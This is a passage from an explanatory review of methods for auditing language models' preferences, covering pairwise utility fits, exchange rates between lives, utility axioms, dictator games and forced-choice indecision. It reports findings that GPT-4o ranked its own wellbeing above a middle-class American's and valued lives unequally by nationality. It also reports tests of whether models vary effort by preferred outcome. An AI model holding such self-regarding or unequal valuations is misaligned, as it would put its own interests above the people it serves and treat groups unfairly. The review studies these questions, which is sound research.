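Joint formats also introduce effects unrelated to priorities about the whole system. Applicants listed first gained about 0.11 positions in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect they measured. In Roy and colleagues' lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last. An auditor therefore can't correct for order with one standard adjustment. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested two older models for the attraction effect, in which a candidate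 becomes more popular when the list also includes someone similar but clearly worse. It averaged over every order of the candidates to remove position effects. A model with this bias could choose differently in joint and separate decisions even if it had no priority about anyone's share.

Allocation experiments come closer to the two-goods example, because the same recipients compete repeatedly. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models assigned tasks one at a time to 12 smaller models of varying ability. After each task, the allocator received updated measures of efficiency (successes relative to cost) and of how unequally the tasks had been distributed. It also saw the three most recent rounds.

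The experiment scored equality on a scale where 1 means every recipient gets the same number of tasks. The language models scored between 0.42 and 0.64. Choosing recipients at random scored 0.82, and giving each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 0.96. Information about inequality was evidently not enough to make the models share tasks evenly. But without a matching condition in which the models allocated each task with no history, the scores don't show whether the information changed their decisions.

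Shi and colleagues interpret the results as a strong utilitarian orientation, with most models putting total output ahead of equality. The efficiency figures make this less certain. A simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best returns so far scored 122 on efficiency, while no language model scored above 70. GPT-5-High had the lowest equality score of the 20 and an efficiency score of only 44. It may have prioritised efficiency but judged the recipients badly, or it may have had no consistent priority and kept choosing familiar ones.

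## What have pairwise audits of language models found?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models pairwise questions to find out what the models value, and concluded that large models have coherent value systems. Several later audits have used the same procedure or tested its assumptions.

### The standard procedure

The main experiment used 500 outcomes, each a short text such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The procedure has five steps.

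1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. The model may answer only "A" or "B".
2. Ask ten times in one order and ten times with the outcomes swapped.
3. Combine the 20 answers into one percentage. If the model picks the kayak nine times in one order and seven times in the other, the result is 80%.
4. Fit a Thurstone model to the percentages for many pairs. The fit gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x).
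5. Use the fitted utilities to predict the answers for pairs that the fit did not use.

The fitted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 0.9 and y has 0.3, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x 80% of the time. With a spread of 1 each, the figure falls to 66%.

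Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to test 20 times each. Mazeika and colleagues tested 8,965 of them. They started with a random selection, then favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

For GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the majority answer for 92.0% of the set-aside pairs. On average, 90.3% of the model's answers to a given question favoured the same outcome. Simulated random answers scored 50.3% and 58.7% on the same measures. More capable models gave more coherent answers, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

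### What a coherent ranking establishes

An auditor can conclude from these results that the answers follow a stable ordering and aren't arbitrary, at least for questions of this kind. The fit has to reproduce 8,965 percentages with only 1,000 numbers, and it would fail if the answers were arbitrary. The model also answers each question separately, so it can't keep its answers consistent by checking what it said before. Zhou and Ackerman's high held-out accuracy also supports this conclusion.

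Coherence alone doesn't justify saying that a model has values of its own. An experiment that Mazeika and colleagues ran for another purpose gives good reason for caution. They instructed Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One network can evidently produce several orderly rankings, depending on whom it is told to be. The ranking it gives without such an instruction could be a prediction of what a helpful assistant would say.

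Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a network's internal activations, to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. The probes did little better than chance on small models, but on large ones came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities themselves. So large models seem to represent something like a utility for each outcome. However, a respondent who averages over backgrounds has such a number for each outcome whatever their priorities are, so finding it doesn't show that the priorities are separable.

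### Working out an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the number of units of one thing that a respondent treats as equal to one unit of another. To calculate it, Mazeika and colleagues elicit utilities for different quantities, such as different numbers of lives in each country, and fit a curve for each good X:

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of one unit, and a measures how fast utility rises with the number of units. To use invented values, suppose a is 0.4 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 0.92 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One life in Japan then has a utility of 0.92. For N lives in the United States to match it, 0.4 ln N must equal 0.92, so ln N is 2.3 and N is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o, ten American lives to one Japanese life.

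A rate of ten to one sounds like an extreme preference, but the answers behind it may be fairly mild. If every outcome has a spread of 1, the respondent in this example prefers one life in Japan to one in the United States only 74% of the time. The exchange rate also depends on how strongly the respondent reacts to numbers:

| Value of a | Preference for Japan with equal numbers | American lives per Japanese life |
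|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 9,900 |

A respondent whose choices depend little on quantity can therefore have an enormous exchange rate even with a modest preference for one good. If the weight on quantity, *a*, differs between the goods, the exchange rate also changes with the quantity. With *a* at 0.5 for Japan and 0.4 for the United States, one Japanese life still equals ten American lives, but ten Japanese lives equal about 177 American lives.

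GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These findings date from early 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

A model's answers also depend on what it assumes about the rest of the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their questions describe outcomes relative to a baseline that the prompt does not specify. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on the news that it has been cured. They found little distortion from this in practice and recommend more research on it. They are mainly concerned that different models may assume different baselines, but the problem also affects how to interpret a single model's answers.

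For example, a respondent may favour patients in Pakistan because they want everyone to have the same chance of survival and assume that patients there have a worse one. Another respondent who simply valued Pakistani lives more could produce the same exchange rate. If the chances became equal, only the first respondent would stop favouring patients in Pakistan.

Later work suggests that models other than GPT-4o also value lives unequally. Arctotherium (2025), a blogger, put thousands of moral dilemmas to a range of models. Most of them valued the lives of men, white people and US immigration officers less than other lives, and only Grok, made by xAI, appeared truly egalitarian. A model's rankings may not be fixed, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rankings of countries shift with the context in which a model is deployed.

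"Egalitarian" here means that the model values lives in different groups equally, so its exchange rates are close to 1. This is different from wanting an equal distribution. A respondent who cares only about equal distribution could also give evenly split answers, but would object strongly to a rule that saves only one of the groups.

### Testing the axioms of utility

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested whether a utility function could explain how models choose between investments. They gave twelve models menus of assets, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return tends to vary). In one example, option A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to answer with a single letter.

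For models whose inner workings are public, Buchanan and Foster did not need to sample answers. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the logits determine the probabilities. The odds of answering A over B are

exp((logit of A − logit of B) / temperature)

where the temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logits as scores and β equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

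An analyst who knew β could work out how much weight a respondent puts on an inseparable priority, but reading the logits does not solve the identification problem, because a logit is not a utility. Buchanan and Foster assume that logits equal utilities multiplied by an unknown scale, plus a constant for each prompt. Reading the logits removes the sampling error but leaves the strength of the preference as uncertain as before.

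They ran six tests:

| Axiom | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the options on the menu |
| Reflexivity | Give identical options the same probability, whatever their labels |
| Monotonicity | Prefer more return for the same risk, and less risk for the same return |
| Transitivity | Avoid choosing in cycles |
| Continuity | Respond gradually to small changes in return and risk |
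| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two options when a third joins the menu |

The models scored perfectly or nearly so on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and worst on reflexivity and independence. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a clearly worse asset could change the strength of a model's preferences among the others. The order of preference usually stayed the same, except when two options were close.

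Every model was risk averse, but to different degrees. In one common formula, an option's value is its expected return minus γ/2 times the square of its standard deviation, and a higher γ means more risk aversion. In the example, someone with a γ of about 4.7 would be indifferent between the two options, and anyone with a higher γ would choose A. Buchanan and Foster estimated a single risk-aversion number for each model. They also fine-tuned (further trained) an open model to have a number set in advance, and it chose as intended.

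These results are stronger evidence about a model's preferences within single menus than about how it would manage money as a whole. An investment that pays out in wet years reduces an investor's total risk if their other savings pay out in dry years, and increases it if those savings also pay out in wet years. Concern about total risk can therefore be inseparable, meaning that the value of one investment depends on the others held. A menu that describes each option as a complete portfolio cannot show how a model would combine several options.

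### How much is due to the format of the prompt?

Some critics argue that audits like these measure reactions to the prompt and not values. Their objection has clear support, since GPT-4o always answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that they ask each question in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is recorded as evenly split. They also argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference this way. When they changed the offer to a choice between $10,000 and $1,000, GPT-4o's answer depended on the amount rather than the position. Across many models, averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting answers that were not used in the fitting.

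This is a good answer to the claim that the ranking is only an effect of position. A constant bias towards one letter helps each outcome equally often, so it can't determine which one ranks higher, but it can distort how large the gap between them appears. In the next table, a respondent follows the Bradley-Terry formula but adds 3 to the score of whichever option is labelled A.

| True lead | Preference with no pull towards A | Average over both orders with the pull | Lead inferred from the average |
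|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 2.8 |

One lead is five times the other, but the averaged answers make it look almost 14 times as large. Balancing the order therefore preserves the ranking better than it preserves exchange rates, which depend on the sizes of the differences. The example also raises a doubt about the indifference explanation, because a respondent with a real but modest preference and a stronger pull towards A would give nearly even averages too.

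Position is only one feature of a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language (seven in all), spelling and punctuation, the phrasing of the question and the labels of the options. They even placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities remained highly correlated throughout. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) likewise found that rewording prompts changed models' decisions in concrete scenarios by about 2.5%, compared with 9.3% for answers to a questionnaire about values. (These figures are coefficients of variation, which express the spread of the results as a percentage of their average.)

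Neither result fully addresses the criticism. A list that ranges from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact will produce a high correlation as long as the large differences persist, even if close comparisons reverse. Exchange rates between nationalities may depend on those close comparisons. Language models wrote the rewordings in *Knowing But Not Doing* and were told to make the prompt clear, so the rewordings were unlikely to change the question.

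Critics can point to wording changes that do alter the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits a study that asked models "Should I pull the lever?" in a trolley problem, and one of its variants asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The original question asks for advice, which a model may be reluctant to give, while the variant asks for a judgement. The paper argues that no wording gives privileged access to the model's underlying disposition, and that when answers differ between wordings, the difference is itself a finding that needs explaining. This seems right, and it applies to surveys of people too. It gives auditors a reason to report results for several wordings, but it doesn't show that there is nothing stable to measure.

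### Sharing money in a single allocation

Some audits look for a concern with equality by asking a model to divide money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download) play the dictator game. Player A decides what share of a pot of money to offer player B. If B refuses, A keeps the whole pot, so a player A who cares only about money should offer nothing.

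Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made little difference. For some models, the point of view in the prompt mattered much more. Cook and colleagues compared three prompts, in which the model advised player A, took part directly, or read a third-person description and then took the role of player A. Their regression estimates imply the following offers when the pot is small and the prompt doesn't ask for reasons.

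| Model | As adviser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

A model that shares when it plays the game itself but advises its client to keep everything could still have stable preferences, if it consistently puts the interests of the person it is helping first. The difference between the first-person and third-person offers is harder to explain this way, because the model plays the same role in both. Cook and colleagues also disguised the social setting, for instance as a currency exchange, and offers again moved towards self-interest. Directly changing the models' internal activations had a similar effect, while telling a model to adopt a persona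 worked less well.

To measure the concern with equality, they used a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For offers of up to half, the value of an offer to player A is

value = A's share − g × (A's share − B's share)

where g is the strength of A's dislike of having more than B. Keeping everything is worth 1 − g, and an even split is worth 0.5. The even split is therefore better whenever g is above 0.5. A second penalty applies if A ends up with less than B.

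The value of g was about 1.5 for Phi 4, 3.7 for OLMo 2 and 0.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. Cook and colleagues compare their estimates with human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two penalties. A person whose g equaled either average would keep everything. The researchers conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

The models' explanations cast some doubt on this. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if B refuses, but in the dictator game a refusal costs A nothing. Phi 4 may have been following a strategy for the wrong game rather than a sense of fairness. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but Cook and colleagues agree that familiarity with the research literature could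 have influenced the offers. They did not try to separate this influence from the models' preferences.

Even a real aversion to inequality in this game would differ from the even-sharing priority in the two-goods example. The Fehr-Schmidt penalty depends only on how one pot is divided, so the gain from choosing an even split over an unequal one is the same whatever happened to other pots. This makes the priority separable. An even-sharing priority for a whole rule instead depends on what each person receives in total.

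Suppose someone divides two equal pots between two people, a and b. One respondent dislikes inequality within each pot, and another dislikes inequality in the two people's totals.

| Question | Dislikes inequality within each pot | Dislikes inequality in the totals |
|---|---|---|
| The only pot | Even split | Even split |
| Second pot, after a received all of the first | Even split | Everything to b |
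| Second pot, after b received all of the first | Even split | Everything to a |

The dictator game includes only the first question, and both respondents answer it the same way. If the pots were indivisible, the second respondent would insist on one pot each, while the first would be indifferent, like the people with narrow equity concerns in Exley and Kessler's study. High values of g are therefore not evidence that a model would share goods evenly when it allocates them one at a time.

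### Checking one type of question against another

All of these fits assume that a single set of utilities underlies the answers. A fit to one type of question can't test whether the same utilities would explain answers to another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this with six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026). Each prompt described a person's preferences, and the model had to judge what flights, apartments or hotel rooms were worth to that person, rather than state its own preferences.

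They used two types of question. An item query asked for the most the person would pay for an item, without giving its price. An offer-pair query gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. With invented numbers:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the person would pay | $200 | $260 |
| Listed price | $150 | $180 |
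| Benefit after paying | $50 | $80 |

According to these item queries, the person would prefer room 2 until its price rose by $30, when they would become indifferent. An offer-pair query should give the same answer on average. If the model instead answers that room 2 must become $10 cheaper for the person to be indifferent, the two answers differ by $40 and imply different preferred rooms.

Ford and colleagues tested for one underlying utility in two ways. First, they assigned the items the dollar values that best fit all the answers together, then measured the remaining error. This test assumed only that the benefit of an offer is the item's value minus its price. Second, they compared pairs of estimates directly, as in the hotel example. They had each model answer 300 different queries 15 times each to separate random variation between answers from lasting disagreement.

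No model passed. The queries formed nine groups, each with one description of a person and one set of items. Five models failed in all nine after a correction for multiple tests, and Qwen 3.6 failed in four. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of typical prices, then the results of comparing item queries with offer-pair queries.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Comparisons with a significant disagreement | Comparisons that favoured opposite offers |
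|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

The last column counts only reversals that were clear despite the random variation. Claude Opus 4.8 had six in 48 comparisons. So the disagreements were common and sometimes large, but they seldom changed which offer ranked higher.

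Each hotel fit had only three values to adjust for 23 queries, while each flight fit had 19 for 38 queries and could absorb more of the disagreement. The high figures for hotels therefore don't necessarily mean that the models understand hotels less well. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but the fewest significant disagreements, probably because its answers varied more from one call to the next, which would make any disagreement harder to confirm.

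Ford and colleagues also checked whether the offer-pair answers give the same total when going from room 1 to room 2 through a third room as when going directly. Depending on the model, 6% to 69% of these comparisons showed a significant disagreement, but reversals were rare. The models were thus more consistent within one type of question than between the two types.

The cause is unclear. One plausible explanation is that a model may adjust its valuation towards the prices it sees, since only the offer-pair query mentions prices. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of query, so they can't separate this from other effects of phrasing. A person with a tight budget might also break the study's assumption about prices without being inconsistent.

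The result matters for exchange rates because they also depend on the sizes of utilities. A rate derived from choices between lives may not match the number a model would give when asked for the trade-off directly, and Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny ranking nationalities when asked outright. People also change what they would pay depending on how they are asked. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, so their audit can't show whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they are supposed to judge.

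## What happens when a respondent is forced to choose?

Most pairwise audits accept only two answers, A or B, so a respondent with no clear preference still has to pick one. A person deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich has little reason to choose either. A person choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers has strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si, who give these examples, call the first case indifference and the second conflict.

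### How a forced answer hides the difference

In their account, a respondent adds up the weighted case for each output separately. A score model uses only the lead, which is the difference between the two sums. Indecision also depends on the total of the two sums. If the total is below a threshold (0.25 in this example), the respondent is indifferent. If the total reaches the threshold but the lead is less than a set fraction of it (25% here), the respondent is in conflict. Otherwise, the respondent has a clear preference.

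| Case for a | Case for b | Total | Lead of a | Lead as share of total | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 79% | Indifference |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 20% | Conflict |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 43% | Prefers a |

If all three respondents have to choose and follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a β of 10, each picks option a in 82% of answers. The score model therefore assigns the same strength of preference for a to the respondent who barely cares, the one who is torn and the one who has made up their mind.

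Forcing a choice hides from the designer whether a respondent was indifferent or in conflict. Flanigan and Si prove that if all of a respondent's priorities are separable, being in conflict over a question means also being in conflict over any two rules that differ only in their answer to that question. The same holds for indifference. A designer who knew where people were indifferent could use those cases to reach a compromise, and would know to take more care where people were in conflict.

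The account has no separate category for people who refuse certain trade-offs altogether, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge.

### Indecision in kidney interviews

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports online interviews with 20 members of the public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant talked through three choices, each between two patients. In one choice, the first patient had one dependent and would live 10 more years, while the second had no dependents and would live 20 more. A participant who faced this choice said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

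Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts for five signs of indecision: saying that the choice was hard, changing one's mind mid-sentence, going back and forth, hedging at length, and expressing discomfort at having to choose. They did this by hand and, separately, with a language model. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs in at least two of their three choices. Between 26 and 34 of the 60 choices therefore contained a sign.

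The interviews are good evidence that people find these questions difficult, but weaker evidence that they have no preference. The hedges included "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they are fairly sure, and people naturally go back and forth when explaining their reasoning to an interviewer. It would help to know how often the same people hedged or went back and forth when the choice was easy.

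### When people can flip a coin

In an experiment by McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (*Indecision Modeling*, 2020), participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

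To predict the forced answers from the free ones, an analyst has to decide how to treat the coin flips. If undecided people think again when forced and reach a definite answer, the analyst can drop the coin flips. If they answer at random, the analyst should count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient. The table compares both methods with the forced group's actual answers. The "majority patient" is the one who got more votes on a given question.

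| | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, flips split | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |

Neither method reproduces the forced result, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both at the 1% level. (Each person gave 15 answers, which are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test suggests.)

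If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have chosen the majority patient about 71% of the time when forced. They leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. So choosing the coin does not always mean that the two patients seem equal, since some people apparently know which patient they would pick but would still rather not decide. McElfresh and colleagues cite psychological research in which people facing moral choices do not want to "play god" and prefer that someone or something else take responsibility.

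How undecided people choose when they have to can determine which option wins. In an invented example from the same paper, option X beats option Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. When the same 16 people can decline, Y leads by 5 votes to 4, with 7 undecided.

Dropping the undecided answers can also remove the most useful ones. One of the paper's models describes a person who decides only if one option is better on every attribute by some margin, and otherwise flips a coin. Apart from random error, this person's definite answers never involve a trade-off, so any set of positive weights would fit them. An analyst who kept only those answers would learn nothing about how the person weighs age against dependents.

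Dickerson and colleagues found that language models from 2024 and 2025 appeared less willing than people to choose a coin flip. In 14 questions without that option, people gave the less popular answer 17.3% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for eight models. This is weak evidence about indecision, because each model's answers came from 60 runs of the same model, while the human answers came from many different people. One person asked the same question 60 times might also give the same answer every time. Further training on a small set of human decisions made the models express more indecision, though their indecision still did not fully match people's.

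### What forced answers do to the inferred weights

Flanigan and Si used simulations to measure the damage from forced answers. In each simulated case, a system chooses one of five candidates, each with five features that take values between 0 and 1. The respondent has one priority for each feature. All five priorities are separable, so a score model can represent them and any errors must have another cause. The researchers drew 40 sets of true weights at random, using a method that usually makes one or two priorities dominate.

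A learning program asked each simulated respondent to compare pairs of candidates and estimated the weights, on the assumption that the answers followed Bradley-Terry. Respondents with a clear preference did answer this way. Those who were indifferent or in conflict settled the question in one of three ways:

- They flipped a coin.
- They followed their most important priority that favoured either candidate.
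- They chose the candidate whose features were most like their own.

The error in the weights is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights, which can't exceed 2. It reached 14% to 24% of that maximum, depending on how respondents chose when they were undecided. The error was negligible when respondents followed the formula throughout.

The estimated weights shifted towards whatever the respondents fell back on. If they used their main priority, its estimated weight was too high in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. If they favoured candidates like themselves, the weights moved towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs. If they flipped a coin, the estimates had errors but neither bias.

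Language models could plausibly use similar fallbacks when audited. If a model always answers "A" when it is indifferent, its answers look like coin flips once the auditor averages over both orders of the options. A model that falls back on the same principle whenever it is undecided would seem to give that principle more weight than it does.

### Why the average and the worst case differ

Large errors in the weights made the average decision only slightly worse. Flanigan and Si express average regret as a percentage of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case regret as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

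| How respondents settled indecision | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their main priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

A smaller example shows how both columns can be right. Suppose the two priorities are extra years of life, with a true weight of 0.7, and dependents, with a true weight of 0.3. The analyst estimates 0.8 and 0.2. If we draw each patient's scores on both priorities at random between 0 and 1, the estimated weights pick the wrong patient in about 5% of pairs. The average loss is about 0.6% of the typical gap between two patients, because the wrong picks usually happen when the patients are nearly equal.

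Now suppose patient P scores 1 on dependents and patient Q scores 0, while Q is ahead by 0.26 on years of life. Under the true weights, P leads by 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.26, or about 0.12. Under the estimated weights, P's lead is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.26, slightly below zero, so the system wrongly picks Q. P's true lead is about 12% of the largest possible gap, close to the maximum of 12.5% for any mistake these estimates can produce. A mistake this large requires an unusual pair, in which one patient is far ahead on the underweighted feature and moderately behind on the other.

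Flanigan and Si find the worst case for each set of weights. They consider every possible difference between two candidates for which the estimated weights favour the wrong one, and pick the difference with the greatest loss under the true weights.

The method also explains why coin flips did better on average than following the main priority, but worse in the worst case. When a rule gives too much weight to the respondent's main priority, its mistakes still favour candidates who do well on something the respondent cares about. Mistakes from coin flips are unrelated to the true weights, so the search can find a more damaging pair.

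The low averages depend on the simulated candidates' features being independent of one another. On a real waiting list, patients with dependents might tend to have fewer years to gain. Hard trade-offs would then be common, and average regret would probably be higher.

### Letting respondents say they can't decide

An auditor can avoid these distortions by adding a third answer, "I can't decide." This answer can be more informative than a forced one, even though some questions will no longer produce a choice. Suppose P is ahead of Q by 0.6 on years of life, and Q is ahead by 0.6 on dependents. The respondent answers without error and is in conflict when the lead is less than 25% of the total. The table shows what the analyst can conclude about the weight on years of life.

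| Answer | If forced to choose | If allowed not to decide |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 to 1 | 0.625 to 1 |
| Q | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.375 |
| Can't decide | | 0.375 to 0.625 |

Each of the three answers leaves a narrower range than either forced answer. This advantage shrinks if the respondent is undecided very often. For example, if they were undecided whenever the lead was below 80% of the total, "can't decide" would leave a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

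Flanigan and Si compared the two approaches in further simulations with up to 100 questions. These are the results when both thresholds were 0.4.

| What the learning program used | Error in weights after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers that followed Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Definite answers only, undecided ones dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| All answers, including undecided ones | 0.014 | 0.03% |

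When all the answers were used, including the undecided ones, the error fell below 0.05 after roughly 25 questions, a realistic number to ask one person. Forced answers did worse, even though these simulated respondents resolved their indecision exactly as the program assumed. Dropping the undecided answers did worst, partly because the remaining questions were no longer a fair sample. Forced answers did best only when respondents were undecided about most questions. Flanigan and Si consider that result unrealistic because it requires well-behaved forced answers from people who can hardly ever decide.

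Asking respondents whether they were indifferent or in conflict made almost no difference to how fast the program learned. An auditor who only wants the weights can therefore offer a single "can't decide" option. A version of the program that had to estimate the thresholds learned almost as fast as one that knew them in advance.

These gains were found under favourable conditions. The simulated respondents reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random error, while real people may save effort by saying they can't decide. The program also chose each question to be as informative as possible, and Flanigan and Si warn that the benefit may be smaller with random questions. The program was given the features that mattered, and it assumed the right explanation of indecision. If people decline to choose because they don't want the responsibility, a program that treats this as a sign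 of a close trade-off may estimate the wrong weights.

### Language models that can decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving language models neutral options. They asked 24 models about 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get a "stated" ranking, they asked which of two values should generally take priority. To get a "revealed" ranking, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action. In some versions, the models could also answer that the two were equal, or that it depended or they couldn't decide.

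Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers to the abstract questions were neutral. The models differed more on the dilemmas. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly chose an action, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them.

Mahajan and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each model's two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

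| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

An auditor could thus report that the same model's choices largely contradict or largely support its stated priorities, depending on which answers the auditor allows. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the increase to neutral options filtering out weak preferences and leaving firmer ones. This is plausible, since forcing a choice between two values the model barely distinguishes adds noise to the ranking.

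But they leave neutral answers out of the rankings, which makes the correlations hard to compare. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. A model that is neutral on 95% of them gives a definite answer on only six, but linking 16 values into one ranking takes at least 15 comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models only if they were neutral more than 99% of the time. The low correlations in the last row are therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values. The researchers call the correlation unreliable when so few definite choices remain, and recommend including neutrality in the analysis.

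Each model also received its own stated ranking as instructions before the dilemmas. If the ranking described priorities the model already followed, these instructions should not have lowered the correlation. But they lowered it in many models, and consistently in the Claude models.

The neutral answers are ambiguous. "Equal" could mean that neither value matters much in the comparison, or that both matter a lot. The other neutral option combined "it depends" with "I cannot decide", although these can mean different things. A model may have a firm view on privacy versus security in every case and still reasonably say that their general order depends on the circumstances, as would any respondent with an inseparable priority.

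## Do the inferred priorities predict what a model says and does elsewhere?

Fitted utilities very accurately predict a model's answers to more questions of the same kind. An auditor usually wants to predict other behaviour too, such as whether the model will work harder to bring about an outcome it ranks higher, recommend that outcome to users, or choose it during another task.

### Offering a model an outcome it prefers

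Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes work as incentives. For each of seven models, they ranked outcomes within four categories: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The 28 fits had a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the outcomes.

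The judges called a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. When they picked a winner, they chose the piece written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The same result would appear if the models always wrote as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran further comparisons with the same tasks and judges. In one comparison, both prompts offered funding for care at a children's hospital, but only one prompt ended with an instruction to take the greatest possible care.

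| Difference between the prompts | Side counted as the winner | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard, or none | Instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

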